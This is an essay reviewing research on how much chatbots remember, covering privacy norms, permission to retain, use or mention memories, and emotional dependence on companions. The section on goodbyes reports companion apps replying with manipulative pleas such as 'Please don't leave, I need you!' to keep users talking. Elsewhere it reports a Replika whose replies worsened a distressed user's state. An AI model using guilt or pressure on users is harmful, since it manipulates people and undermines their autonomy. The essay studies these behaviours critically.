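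If this is right, complaints about forgetful chatbots and complaints about dossiers are both about how much an AI remembers. The daughter who has to explain her father's death twice would be better off if it remembered more, while someone whose assistant connects her health, work and marriage might be better off if it remembered less.

The proposal is hard to test as it stands. Dorri and Zwick don't explain how to combine the four dimensions into a single amount, so it is unclear, for example, whether an exact log that the model can't read gives the company a larger advantage than a vague summary that the model uses every day. They also don't say where the threshold is, so a researcher who found that memory helped people could always say the threshold hadn't been reached. One experiment they suggest would compare an assistant that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps them for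 two years. That could show which is better, but finding a rise followed by a fall would require at least three retention periods.

Well-being may also be the wrong thing to measure. A user who doesn't know that a company kept her chats won't feel watched, so her well-being might not fall. Yet the company would have the same power over her as over a user who knew and worried about it.

### Six principles for design

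Dorri and Zwick suggest six ways to reduce the imbalance or the harm it does.

| Principle | Some of their examples |
|---|---|
| Align memory with the user's goals | Ask before keeping an episode; organise memories around the user's projects, such as a career change |
| Make memory transparent and open to challenge | Show what the system remembers and why it brought something up; let users correct or delete it |
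| Build in forgetting | Delete or merge old records; give them less weight; ask for fresh consent before risky uses |
| Support human memory instead of replacing it | Show a past decision with its reasons; offer more than one interpretation of it |
| Limit movement between contexts | Keep health, finance and entertainment separate unless the user agrees |
| Establish outside oversight | Set retention limits; enforce rights to erase and transfer data; require independent audits |

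The principle of built-in forgetting owes most to Mayer-Schönberger's *Delete*. According to a review by the information scholar Blanchette, Mayer-Schönberger wanted people to choose an expiration date each time they saved a file, partly to remind them that information loses its value. Few people would do that for every message to a chatbot. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried standing rules instead. They collected 179 incidents in which people had wanted an AI to forget something and sorted them into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences. Their system, FENCE, lets users choose categories and then keeps any conversation that falls under them out of memory by default.

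The 15 people who tried FENCE found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. This is encouraging for Dorri and Zwick's principle, but the sample is small, and the researchers chose people who had already wanted an AI to forget something. FENCE also only controls what enters the AI's memory, not what the company keeps in its log.

That distinction affects most promises to forget. *Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) argues that forgetting in data systems is more than a single operation such as deleting a record. Basu makes a similar point about people, distinguishing no-trace forgetting, which leaves nothing behind, from archiving, which makes information harder to reach, and siloing, which keeps it from affecting the rest of one's thinking. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control is closest to siloing, so the company could still cite the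 March chat in a dispute. Some users seem to understand this. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, people removed conversations from a companion's memory to shape what it "knew" about them, but one participant was sure that the provider kept a copy.

Transparency has a similar limitation. Dorri and Zwick predict that it will increase trust "even when underlying memory asymmetry remains high". If so, a company could win people's trust with a well-designed settings page while keeping all of its advantage. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which users rated a chatbot with memory higher if they could see its memories and lower if they couldn't. This finding fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that the users gained any power.

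### Memory as an aid

In 2009, the year *Delete* appeared, the computer engineers Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell published a book in favour of remembering everything, and Blanchette reviewed the two books together. Bell had spent years digitising his own life at Microsoft Research, and expected such records to improve work, learning and health. Doctors, for instance, could see a detailed history of a patient's diet and vital signs instead of relying on a vague account. He and Gemmell accepted that an accurate record might be painful, but concluded that "better memory is really better".

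A chatbot can offer some of this already. While her father was alive, the daughter could have asked it when his tablets changed and taken the answer to his doctor. Dorri and Zwick accept that a chatbot's memory can help in this way, and expect that people who see AI as an extension of their own memory will view the imbalance more favourably.

The deeper disagreement is about who controls the record. Bell and Gemmell imagined recording equipment in the hands of millions of individuals and private organisations. Dorri and Zwick limit their theory to cases in which people can't reconstruct the full history without the AI's help. That excludes much ordinary chatbot use, because people can usually scroll back through chats they haven't deleted. If the daughter can also export her chats, she has the same words as the company and can search them, take them to another service or present them in a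 dispute.

A copy of the record still wouldn't make the two sides equal. The company could compare her conversations with many other users' to learn what persuades people like her, and it would still control how the system chose memories for its replies. Access to the record helps most against control of the story and dependence, and much less against the strategic use of memories.

Blanchette also criticises both books' assumption that digital records can provide near-perfect memory. File formats become obsolete, hard drives fail, and every archive leaves things out. The March transcript is an exact record of what the daughter typed, but it contains only her side of the quarrel, written on a bad evening, and nothing about why her brother stayed away. Having her own copy wouldn't correct that, and rereading it in November might make her angry with him again.

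## The case for judging each use of a memory, not the amount stored

By September, the daughter's father has been dead for four months. Suppose her chatbot has stored that fact. If she asks for help with the letter to his old colleagues, she will want the reply to take account of it. If she asks what to cook for a friend's birthday and the reply includes a line about how hard this year must have been, she may wish the chatbot had not mentioned it, even though the amount stored is the same in both cases.

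A third group of writers therefore thinks that the debate should be about whether a system uses a given detail with permission, at a suitable moment and in a suitable way, rather than how much it stores. By this standard, a chatbot with three saved notes could do worse than one with a huge memory.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

This view draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people aren't hiding anything. She argued that people share information within social contexts, such as medicine or friendship, and that each context has norms about where the information may go. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her heart, but she would be angry if the doctor told her employer.

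In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum lists five things to specify before judging a flow of information: its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves. She calls this condition the transmission principle, and her examples include consent and confidentiality. She also rejects the idea that privacy means keeping data to a minimum, which is why the theory appeals to people who care more about how data is used than how much is stored.

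It fits chatbots a little awkwardly. The daughter tells ChatGPT about her father in March, and ChatGPT brings it up with her in September. The information hasn't reached anyone new, but its purpose has changed, because she originally mentioned his illness to get advice about his drugs. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes this as migration between contexts, in which a system takes information it legitimately holds in one context into another with different norms. One could also add "use" to the list as a sixth item. Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded that this may be necessary, though her reason is that companies can get data by buying each other.

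The theory also starts by favouring settled norms, but people have had little time to settle any for chatbots. Nissenbaum allows for judging a new practice directly, by the interests, values and purposes involved, but reasonable people could then disagree about the birthday dinner.

Some users seem to reason this way. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults who used or had used AI assistants. Participants mostly disclosed what a task required, such as a need for wheelchair access, and kept diagnoses for medical questions or for when the label would tell the assistant something useful. With memory, a disclosure meant for one task could affect any later conversation. Participants were relieved not to have to repeat themselves, but they also found the information turning up where it didn't belong.

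The communication scholar Sandra Petronio has a related theory about what people expect of those they confide in. Under this theory, people believe they own their private information, and anyone they tell becomes a co-owner who should follow their rules (Petronio and Child, 2020, *Conceptualization and Operationalization*). The rules cover who else may know, how much the confidant may pass on, and what the confidant may decide alone. Breaking them causes "privacy turbulence", which can damage the relationship.

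These rules mainly cover telling third parties, whereas users often complain that a companion has brought something up with the person who confided it. The narrower point that carries over from both theories is that telling someone a fact once doesn't permit every later use of it.

### Keeping, using and mentioning

*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) distinguishes three permissions a user can give a companion: to retain a fact, to use it in a particular context, and to mention it openly. The daughter may be glad for the chatbot to remember her father's death and stop suggesting that she phone him, without wanting to read about his death in every reply.

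Existing controls cover these permissions unevenly. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" mostly controls mentioning, and deleting a note or chat controls retention. Some products also keep a project's memory separate from the rest. But according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, public controls usually only let people edit or disable memory. They rarely show what permission was in force when the system saved a memory.

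Guo and colleagues argue that silent use still counts as use, so a user who forbids a subject hasn't allowed the system to act on it covertly. This seems right as a default, but if the daughter puts her father's death off limits and the chatbot obeys completely, it can't quietly leave a film about a dying parent off a list of suggestions. She might have wanted to forbid only mentioning the death, and the chatbot would need that information.

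### What companion users objected to

The three permissions come from interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. Six took part in an exploratory round. The other eight described specific times when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it or brought it up unasked, and Guo and colleagues drew eight themes from these accounts.

One theme is that a memory has to fit the moment. One woman had been in a low mood, and two days later, while she was happily singing karaoke, her AI companion asked, "are you okay?" Another user's companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict in a role-play to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. A third user asked for something iced to cool down, and the companion warned against cold drinks because of an old preference.

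Users also wanted companions not to bring up subjects they had closed. One had deliberately started a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of it. They wanted memories to change when their circumstances did, but one woman's cold was still recorded as current weeks later. They disliked it when companions inferred a fixed personality from a few remarks, as when one treated a sometimes outgoing user as "introverted". They also wanted recall to be accurate and in proportion. One companion invented a romantic past for a character, and another kept overemphasizing a character's green agate watch.

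The other themes explain why nobody wanted companions to forget everything. Users felt that being remembered showed care, and were frustrated when a system ignored information they had given it. They preferred a companion that picked up where they had left off to one that announced it remembered. One user, for example, liked being asked whether the jasmine she had prepared last time had dried yet. Users also wanted different kinds of control. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others talked about inspecting, correcting or deleting what it kept.

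These accounts give good support to the claim that accurate memories can be unwelcome, but less to the claim that the amount stored doesn't matter. The user who thought "one week is enough" for remembering a passing mood was asking for shorter retention, and anyone who has to supply the same material twice would like more memory. The karaoke case involves perception as well as memory, since a friend in the room would have seen that she was happy, but an app can judge the moment only from the information it receives.

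### Five checks and four ways to handle a memory

Guo and colleagues turned the themes into Reconsider, a long instruction that the model receives along with the user's history and latest message. The model must treat each remembered item as a candidate and use the smallest set that lets it take the message seriously in its reply. Every item goes through five checks in order, and passing one can't make up for failing another. The model must leave out anything the user has ruled out, even if it would be helpful.

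Suppose the item is "her father died in May", and the daughter has just asked for help with the letter to his colleagues.

1. Validity: whose information is it, when does it date from, and does it still hold? It is about her father and still true. It also replaces the March record that he was in hospital.
2. Boundary and permission: has she closed the subject, or asked the chatbot to check with her first? She has done neither.
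3. Marginal value: would the reply be worse without it? Yes, because the model might write as though he were alive.
4. Present justification: is there a reason to use it now? The letter is about him, so there is. The fact that she once confided it, or sounds sad today, wouldn't be enough.
5. Scope: what does the memory actually support? It supports saying that he died in May, but not that the family is still struggling.

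The model then chooses one of four handling modes for that item. For the letter, it would mention the death openly. These invented examples show how other requests that autumn would lead to different choices.

| The daughter's request | Handling mode | What happens to the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the letter to his colleagues | Scoped-Explicit | The draft states that he died in May, without any "I remember" |
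| A film for a quiet evening | Scoped-Implicit | The list leaves out films about dying parents and doesn't explain why |
| A recipe converted to grams | Ignore | The reply doesn't even hint at it |
| Plans for Christmas, after she told the chatbot to check before discussing her family | Ask-First | The reply asks whether to consider anything from earlier chats, without naming the subject |

The procedure still relies on the model's judgement at every step. The daughter might have wanted a film about losing a parent, and the five checks would not settle whether she did.

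### The test with AI judges

To test Reconsider, Guo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios based on what the eight interviewees told them. Five models answered each scenario twice, once with the full procedure and once with a few brief rules, which gave 400 pairs of replies. Two other AI models, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, compared the replies in each pair without being told which was which.

GPT-6 Pro rated the Reconsider reply better in 36.5% of pairs, the ordinary reply better in 21.3%, and the rest as ties, for a net margin of about +15 percentage points. The margin with Fable 5.1 was +23 points. Results varied widely by model (95% confidence intervals in brackets).

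| Model writing the replies | Margin according to GPT-6 Pro | Margin according to Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +41.2 (25.0 to 56.2) | +35.0 (16.2 to 52.5) |
| Gemini | +21.2 (6.2 to 36.2) | +38.8 (21.2 to 56.2) |
| Grok | +17.5 (2.5 to 32.5) | +17.5 (−2.5 to 36.2) |
| Claude | +2.5 (−15.0 to 21.2) | +5.0 (−13.8 to 25.0) |
| GPT | −6.2 (−21.2 to 8.8) | +17.5 (0.0 to 35.0) |

The intervals exclude zero for only three of the five models, and for Grok only when GPT-6 Pro was the judge.

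The procedure improved DeepSeek's reply in one scenario, where a user had spent two weeks worrying about an exam, felt it had gone well and wanted to celebrate. With only the brief rules, DeepSeek suggested setting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about "possibly failing", which brought them up again. With Reconsider, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal, a film or a walk.

In another scenario, a user was sleeping badly because of "that thing", and the history contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. Grok's ordinary reply mentioned both and asked which it was. With Reconsider, Grok said it couldn't guess and asked the user to explain, as a forgetful chatbot would, even though it had the information. Both judges preferred the ordinary reply.

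No user rated the replies, so none of this shows that users prefer Reconsider. The judges are also a doubtful substitute for users. They gave the same verdict on only 220 of the 400 pairs. When both picked a winner, they disagreed on 51% of the pairs written by GPT, compared with 28% of the others. On a separate rating task, each judge gave relatively higher ratings to replies from its own developer's models. Guo and colleagues plan to have experienced companion users rate the same pairs.

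Even the judges' preference may have little to do with memory. Reconsider contains general advice about conversation as well as its five checks, and the brief rules it was compared with had neither. When Guo and colleagues removed only the parts about memory and compared the two versions on DeepSeek and Claude, the full version won by just 5.6 and 7.5 points. For DeepSeek, the margin was about 10 points, down from 35 or more, so much of the original gain on that model probably came from the general advice.

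### Instructions and barriers

Reconsider also can't guarantee that a model won't use a memory it was told to ignore. The context window contains the whole history along with that instruction, so the model can still draw on the forbidden part. To enforce a limit, separate software would have to remove that part before the model reads anything.

Instructions can still work well. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models everyday requests along with histories that contained something sensitive, then scored from 0 to 100 how much the replies used past information that nobody had asked for. With one common memory system, three models scored above 70 and the fourth scored 11. When the researchers added one sentence urging restraint, all four scored 0.3 or less. The stored history was the same, so this is strong evidence that intrusive replies can depend on how a system uses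 its memory rather than how much it has.

Leaving a sensitive memory out is easier than using only as much of it as a request needs, though. In a smaller test where the user returned to a sensitive subject, three of the four models brought in more of the history than the request called for in at least 80% of cases. The *HUSH-Bench* scores also cover only what is visible in a reply, so they would miss a memory that influenced the reply without being mentioned.

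Other designs do put up a barrier. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes SP-Mem, which replaces exact private details with vaguer versions before saving them to searchable memory. It keeps the originals in a separate store and retrieves one only if the task needs it and the user agrees. In tests on requests that needed no private details, exact ones appeared in 0.33% of replies, compared with 16% when the model had the full history. However, all the users were synthetic, and the method suits an email address better than a family quarrel, which has no exact value to replace.

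FENCE, a filter from Xu and colleagues, acts even earlier by keeping chosen categories out of memory, though the model can still use a disclosure in the current conversation. This helps people who realise only after sharing something that they should have opened a temporary chat. But a firm barrier prevents good uses along with bad ones. If the daughter had chosen to exclude emotionally vulnerable experiences, the conversations about her father's death would probably never have reached memory, and she would have to explain it all again in September.

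### The cost of asking

An AI system could ask permission each time it uses a memory, but critics say constant requests would ruin the continuity that makes memory worth having. Asking can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, since "May I mention your father's death?" already mentions it.

The interviews partly support this. Eight of Taheri and colleagues' participants discussed controls for individual messages, and four of the eight rejected the idea. The researchers conclude that people would be better served by control over where information applies, how long the system keeps it and who can see it. None of Guo and colleagues' participants argued against being asked, but that is weak evidence that people would tolerate being asked every day.

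Contextual integrity suggests a solution, because consent is only one of its transmission principles. Friends usually rely on shared norms to decide whether to mention something they know, and ask when they are unsure. Reconsider's Ask-First mode similarly applies only when a memory would plausibly help and either the permission is unclear or the user has requested a check. SP-Mem also asks selectively. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it never asked for permission unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the cases where it should have.

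*Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) considers the question when a memory is being saved. If a user says she is moving too fast and barely slept, the companion, Gumi, can offer to remember those words and ask about them the next day. The memory is saved in the user's own words, with an expiry date and a limit on how often Gumi may recall it. By default, Gumi follows up once and then drops the subject. If Gumi calls her "accelerated" and she replies that she was just happy, her correction replaces the old wording.

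This needs far fewer questions, but someone who agrees on Monday to be asked about her mood on Wednesday can't know that she will be singing karaoke then. The design is also largely untested. Verì has built only part of it, and the month-long pilot had two participants, including Verì. The pilot didn't deliberately test saving, correcting or pausing these memories.

### Whether the amount still matters

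Even if the harm comes from bad uses, a system with a larger memory has more opportunities to misuse it. Suppose a chatbot misjudges one use in a hundred and its mistakes are independent. Over 100 uses, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

*It Takes Two* (2026) reports a similar build-up in a small language model. As facts about a user accumulated over 48 tasks, the share that had leaked into an inappropriate context at least once rose to about 26%. Training the model to judge contexts better kept the figure below 5%. Good judgement evidently makes a large memory much safer, but storing less is a reasonable precaution until systems have that judgement.

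Some designs therefore limit both. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes AI agents that have a fixed memory budget and consider how sensitive each item is when deciding what to drop. Dorri and Zwick suggest "amnesty" controls that let users delete memories from a chosen period.

Dorri and Zwick's worry about power is also hard to address by checking one reply at a time. Each reminder from their imaginary financial adviser could pass all five of Reconsider's checks, even if the bank behind it allowed only reminders that helped its sales. To detect the manipulation, someone would have to compare the reminders the bank allowed with the ones it held back.

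## Whether people become dependent on systems that barely remember them

People were already growing attached to chatbots when the programs could remember very little. Forgetting does put some users off, including a man in Chen and Hiniker's study who didn't turn to his companion after an argument with his mother. If most users reacted this way, few would come to depend on a chatbot with a poor memory. Dorri and Zwick's theory also implies this, since it attributes dependence partly to a shared record that users can't get elsewhere.

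### ELIZA and the early Replika

In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. ELIZA could return to an earlier remark within a conversation, but it carried nothing over to the next one. Weizenbaum wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room. She evidently didn't need it to remember her to want privacy with it. But this was one short conversation, and wanting to talk to a program in private is much less than depending on it.

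Evidence of dependence comes from Replika's first years. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) searched the app's main Reddit forum for terms such as "lonely", "therapist" and "suicidal", and analysed 582 posts by 500 accounts, dating from June 2017 to April 2021. They define emotional dependence as an excessive attachment that continues even when it causes distress.

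Laestadius and colleagues call one part of dependence on Replika role-taking, in which users look after needs they believe the chatbot has. They think role-taking distinguishes this dependence from dependence on, say, social media. One user felt guilty about neglecting their Replika and imagined her sitting by the phone. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having raised a depressed Replika but couldn't delete it, because it was their best friend. The app encouraged role-taking with messages about being lonely and missing the user. A third user, who was close to self-harm and had no "real people" to talk to, got replies that made things worse.

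The search terms picked out posts about mental health, so the study can't show how many Replika users became dependent. It also doesn't report what Replika could recall from one chat to the next. Vidler and Middleweek's word counts, which cover the same forum over nearly the same years, suggest that memory lapses were common.

Still, the early Replika had some memory. In an earlier study, users failed to make friends with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, partly because it had no shared history with them. Laestadius and colleagues think Replika did much better. Users also depended on the particular identity their Replika had developed with them, and some were distraught when an update changed it. A companion that keeps its name and its role as a girlfriend can seem like the same companion even if it can't recall a recent conversation. The posts are therefore evidence of dependence on a system with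 an unreliable memory, not on one with no memory.

### Overreliance and harm in donated conversations

Forum posts show what users chose to tell other people about their companions, but Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read the conversations themselves for *From Reliance to Overreliance*. Adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated chats dated August 2023 to August 2025. The researchers excluded 41 transcripts that were purely role-play, leaving 114 conversations from 110 people.

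Their taxonomy of relational risks separates how someone relies on an AI from what happens as a result. Emotional overreliance is reliance for emotional support that becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, and the taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that may be signs of it. Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the AI, and the taxonomy lists 35 kinds. If a man tells his companion that losing his job has made him miserable, and its reply makes him feel worse, that is relational harm. His original misery isn't, because the job loss caused it. Heavy reliance and harm can each occur without the other.

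The researchers found at least one overreliance behaviour in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. They found observable harm in 12 conversations (10.5%). Five conversations accounted for about 61% of the flagged turns.

It would be a mistake to read 63.2% as the share of users who were dependent, because the most common behaviours are mild.

| Behaviour | Conversations | Share of all 114 |
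|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 50.9% |
| Sharing details of one's private life | 35 | 30.7% |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 19.3% |
| Depending on it for comfort or support | 16 | 14.0% |
| Deferring to it on emotional matters | 13 | 11.4% |
| Treating it as the only one who can meet one's needs | 5 | 4.4% |
| Feeling no need to talk to other people | 5 | 4.4% |
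| Returning compulsively | 1 | 0.9% |

A user who asked about the AI's "life as a spy" was counted as treating it as a genuine companion. The behaviours closest to the definition of overreliance, such as exclusivity and compulsive return, were rare, although Nguyen and colleagues point out that compulsive use is hard to detect from a transcript.

The link between overreliance and harm is also partly a matter of definition, because dependency is itself on the list of harms and makes up 19 of the 117 instances. The researchers report that emotional dependence most often occurred together with dependency, which comes close to counting the same thing twice.

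Nguyen and colleagues don't say what the two apps could recall for these users. Among the 63 donors whose chats had usable timestamps, the median history spanned 0.1 days (about two and a half hours). Memory across sessions can't have mattered much to people who had barely had a second session, but it could have mattered a great deal in the few long conversations where the flagged turns were concentrated.

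Two of the harmful conversations suggest that people can care intensely about a companion that responds badly to what they tell it. A man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. He replied that he was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening. In another conversation, a woman complained that her companion no longer gave her the messages, flowers and poems it once had. The change hurt because she remembered how it used to treat her. Part of the continuity in these relationships comes from the user's memory, whether or not the AI has one.

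### The MIT and OpenAI trial

None of this shows that chatbots caused anyone's dependence. The largest early experiment on their effects came from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

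The researchers measured emotional dependence by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with five statements, none of which mentioned being remembered. One was "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot", and another was about always needing the chatbot to be available.

Most participants didn't become dependent. The average dependence score was 1.45 after the first week, with no clear trend in later weeks. The differences between groups were small. At equal levels of use, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than people using text, and those with the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. People who talked about personal topics scored 0.06 lower than those who chose their own topics.

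Time spent was a better predictor of dependence. Someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.1 points higher. They also tended to be slightly lonelier and to socialise a little less. But a second analysis, which used every weekly score instead of only the final ones, put the link with dependence at 0.03 points and found no clear difference between voice and text.

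The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to use it beyond the minimum. Longer use might have made them dependent, or people who were becoming dependent might have used it for longer. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how using ChatGPT compares with not using it. The researchers also excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, which presumably removed many of the people who found it easiest to stop.

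Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's own account of the trial, that memory was on for all the groups, in both text and voice. The results appeared in March 2025, so this was the early system of saved notes. After a month with a chatbot that could save a few notes, most people's dependence scores were low, though dependence rose among those who used it most. Since nobody had a version without memory, the trial can't show whether the notes contributed to dependence.

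### A year later, and a comparison with word games

Four weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. In a summer 2024 experiment, 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day, working through social and emotional scenarios such as managing stress, while 60 others carried on as usual. After five weeks, the first group felt more attached to the AI, but neither group reported more dependence.

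In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of the same people a year later. They measured problematic use, which people find hard to control and which interferes with the rest of their lives. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI at the end of the experiment scored higher, whether the motive was escape, company, entertainment or practical help. Coming to use AI to manage their feelings explained more of this link than how often they used it.

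The researchers measured problematic use only once, so they can't show that it grew during the year. They analyzed people's motives, not what each assistant could recall, which would have been hard to determine because ChatGPT gained access to users' past chats partway through the year.

One trial did have a comparison group that used no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned people to either chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Everyone in the chatbot group had whatever memory Replika offered, so the trial can't show whether memory made a difference. The reported outcomes also concern people's social lives more than their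 need for the chatbot, and someone could become dependent on it in three weeks without seeing less of their friends.

### Availability and approval

If memory isn't what makes people dependent, the simplest other possible explanation is that a chatbot is always available. Replika's maker advertised it as ready to listen "24/7", and some of the people in Laestadius and colleagues' study said they had nobody else. A chatbot with no memory can still answer at three in the morning, when most friends are asleep. This explanation is plausible, but none of the trials tested it by comparing a chatbot that was always available with one available only at set hours.

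Chatbots also tend to approve of what people tell them. In its review of earlier research, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a cycle in which affirming, seemingly non-judgemental replies encourage people to disclose more. This strengthens the relationship and their reliance on it. Some of Fang and colleagues' results fit this description. Their software classed about 47% of ChatGPT's text messages as empathetic, compared with 29% of those in the neutral voice, and people who used text scored slightly higher on dependence. But people assigned personal topics, who had the most reason to seek sympathy, scored slightly lower than people who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, the link between time spent and dependence was strongest for those discussing impersonal subjects such as budgeting. Some of them may have come to rely on the chatbot more for decisions than for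 comfort.

There is better evidence that a chatbot's manner matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder, then randomly assigned people to different versions. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user.

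People who had a warm version felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who had a cold one. They also felt 10 points more understood and relied on the model about 3 points more. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. Over the month, people found the warm versions less engaging, but their sadness when conversations ended grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers also find in addiction.

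The 6-point rise in sadness is good evidence that warmth causes attachment, because the researchers assigned warmth at random. But a rise in sadness is not dependence, and most of the people recruited for the study hadn't been looking for a companion. The researchers also randomised whether the model could read a user's earlier chats, which made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. The effect of warmth is an average over people whose model could read their earlier chats and people whose model couldn't.

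### Loneliness before the chatbot

Perhaps dependent users were already lonely and would have depended on anything that kept them company. Most of the lonely users in Laestadius and colleagues' study said that loneliness had led them to Replika.

The surveys give this explanation less support. In Suh and colleagues' follow-up, age was the only personal characteristic reliably associated with problematic use; loneliness and mental health were not. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who were lonelier at the start didn't end up clearly more dependent, but that analysis adjusted for dependence measured after the first week, so it would miss any effect loneliness had in the first few days.

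In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) sorted existing users of companion chatbots into groups. Problematic use was highest in the two groups they labelled "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users". The second label suggests that people can depend on a companion without being lonely. Heavier users also had smaller social networks, but Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which came first. The study looked at users' habits and personalities, and the apps these people used presumably differed in what they could recall.

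These findings are compatible if loneliness makes people more likely to try a companion app but has less effect on which of them become dependent. That would explain why loneliness is so prominent on a Replika forum but hard to detect in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT users.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Companies can also design companions to prolong conversations. The clearest evidence comes from how companions respond when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes a test in which an AI model posing as a user chatted with six companion apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 responses to these goodbyes from each app.

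In five of the six apps, an average of 37.4% of responses were emotionally manipulative. The figure ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. The researchers used a new account or a new chat each time to prevent carryover from earlier conversations, so the apps produced pleas to stay without any record of a relationship with the user.

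De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pleas work by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie. It was a single session, so Jessie had no earlier conversations to remember. When the participants said goodbye, they got one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Type of reply | Wording | Average time after goodbye | Average messages after goodbye |
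|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint of something to come | "I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

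All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye, and the hint worked best, mostly by making them curious. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving, and that many were just being polite.

But staying 80 seconds longer isn't dependence. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, which is the opposite of what a dependent user would do. Guilt may work differently on someone who has had a companion for a year, as the Replika users' posts suggest. The study shows that an app can keep people a little longer without remembering anything about them, but not that hundreds of such goodbyes create a habit they can't break.

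### An experiment to isolate memory

Emotional dependence probably doesn't require an AI with a good memory. Replika users became deeply dependent even when the app often forgot things, and features that need no memory, especially warmth, can increase attachment. It is less certain that people would become dependent on a companion that remembered nothing from one day to the next. The ELIZA story and the farewell study involve systems like that, but they cover only single conversations. Even if memory isn't necessary, it could make dependence more common or more severe.

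An experiment to settle this would give everyone the same model, with the same warmth and hours of access, and vary only the memory. It would need at least three groups. In the first, the companion would start from nothing every day. In the second, it would keep the same name and personality and greet the user as an old friend, but have no record of past conversations. In the third, it would remember their conversations. The second group matters because the early Replika's users may have depended on a familiar character more than on its recall.

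Participants would have to open a new chat each day so that the first group didn't get a memory by accident. The researchers would also need to record what the companion recalled and ask people how well they felt remembered, because the two can differ. They would have to check the tone of the replies too, because a companion that asks after someone's father by name may seem warmer, and warmth has effects of its own.

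The trial should last months, because five weeks produced no measurable dependence in 2024. It should recruit people who already want a companion, since scores in general samples are low. At the end, the researchers could withdraw access for a few days and later see who came back unprompted. Guingrich and Graziano did something similar four weeks after their study, when they checked how much people were still using Replika or the word games.

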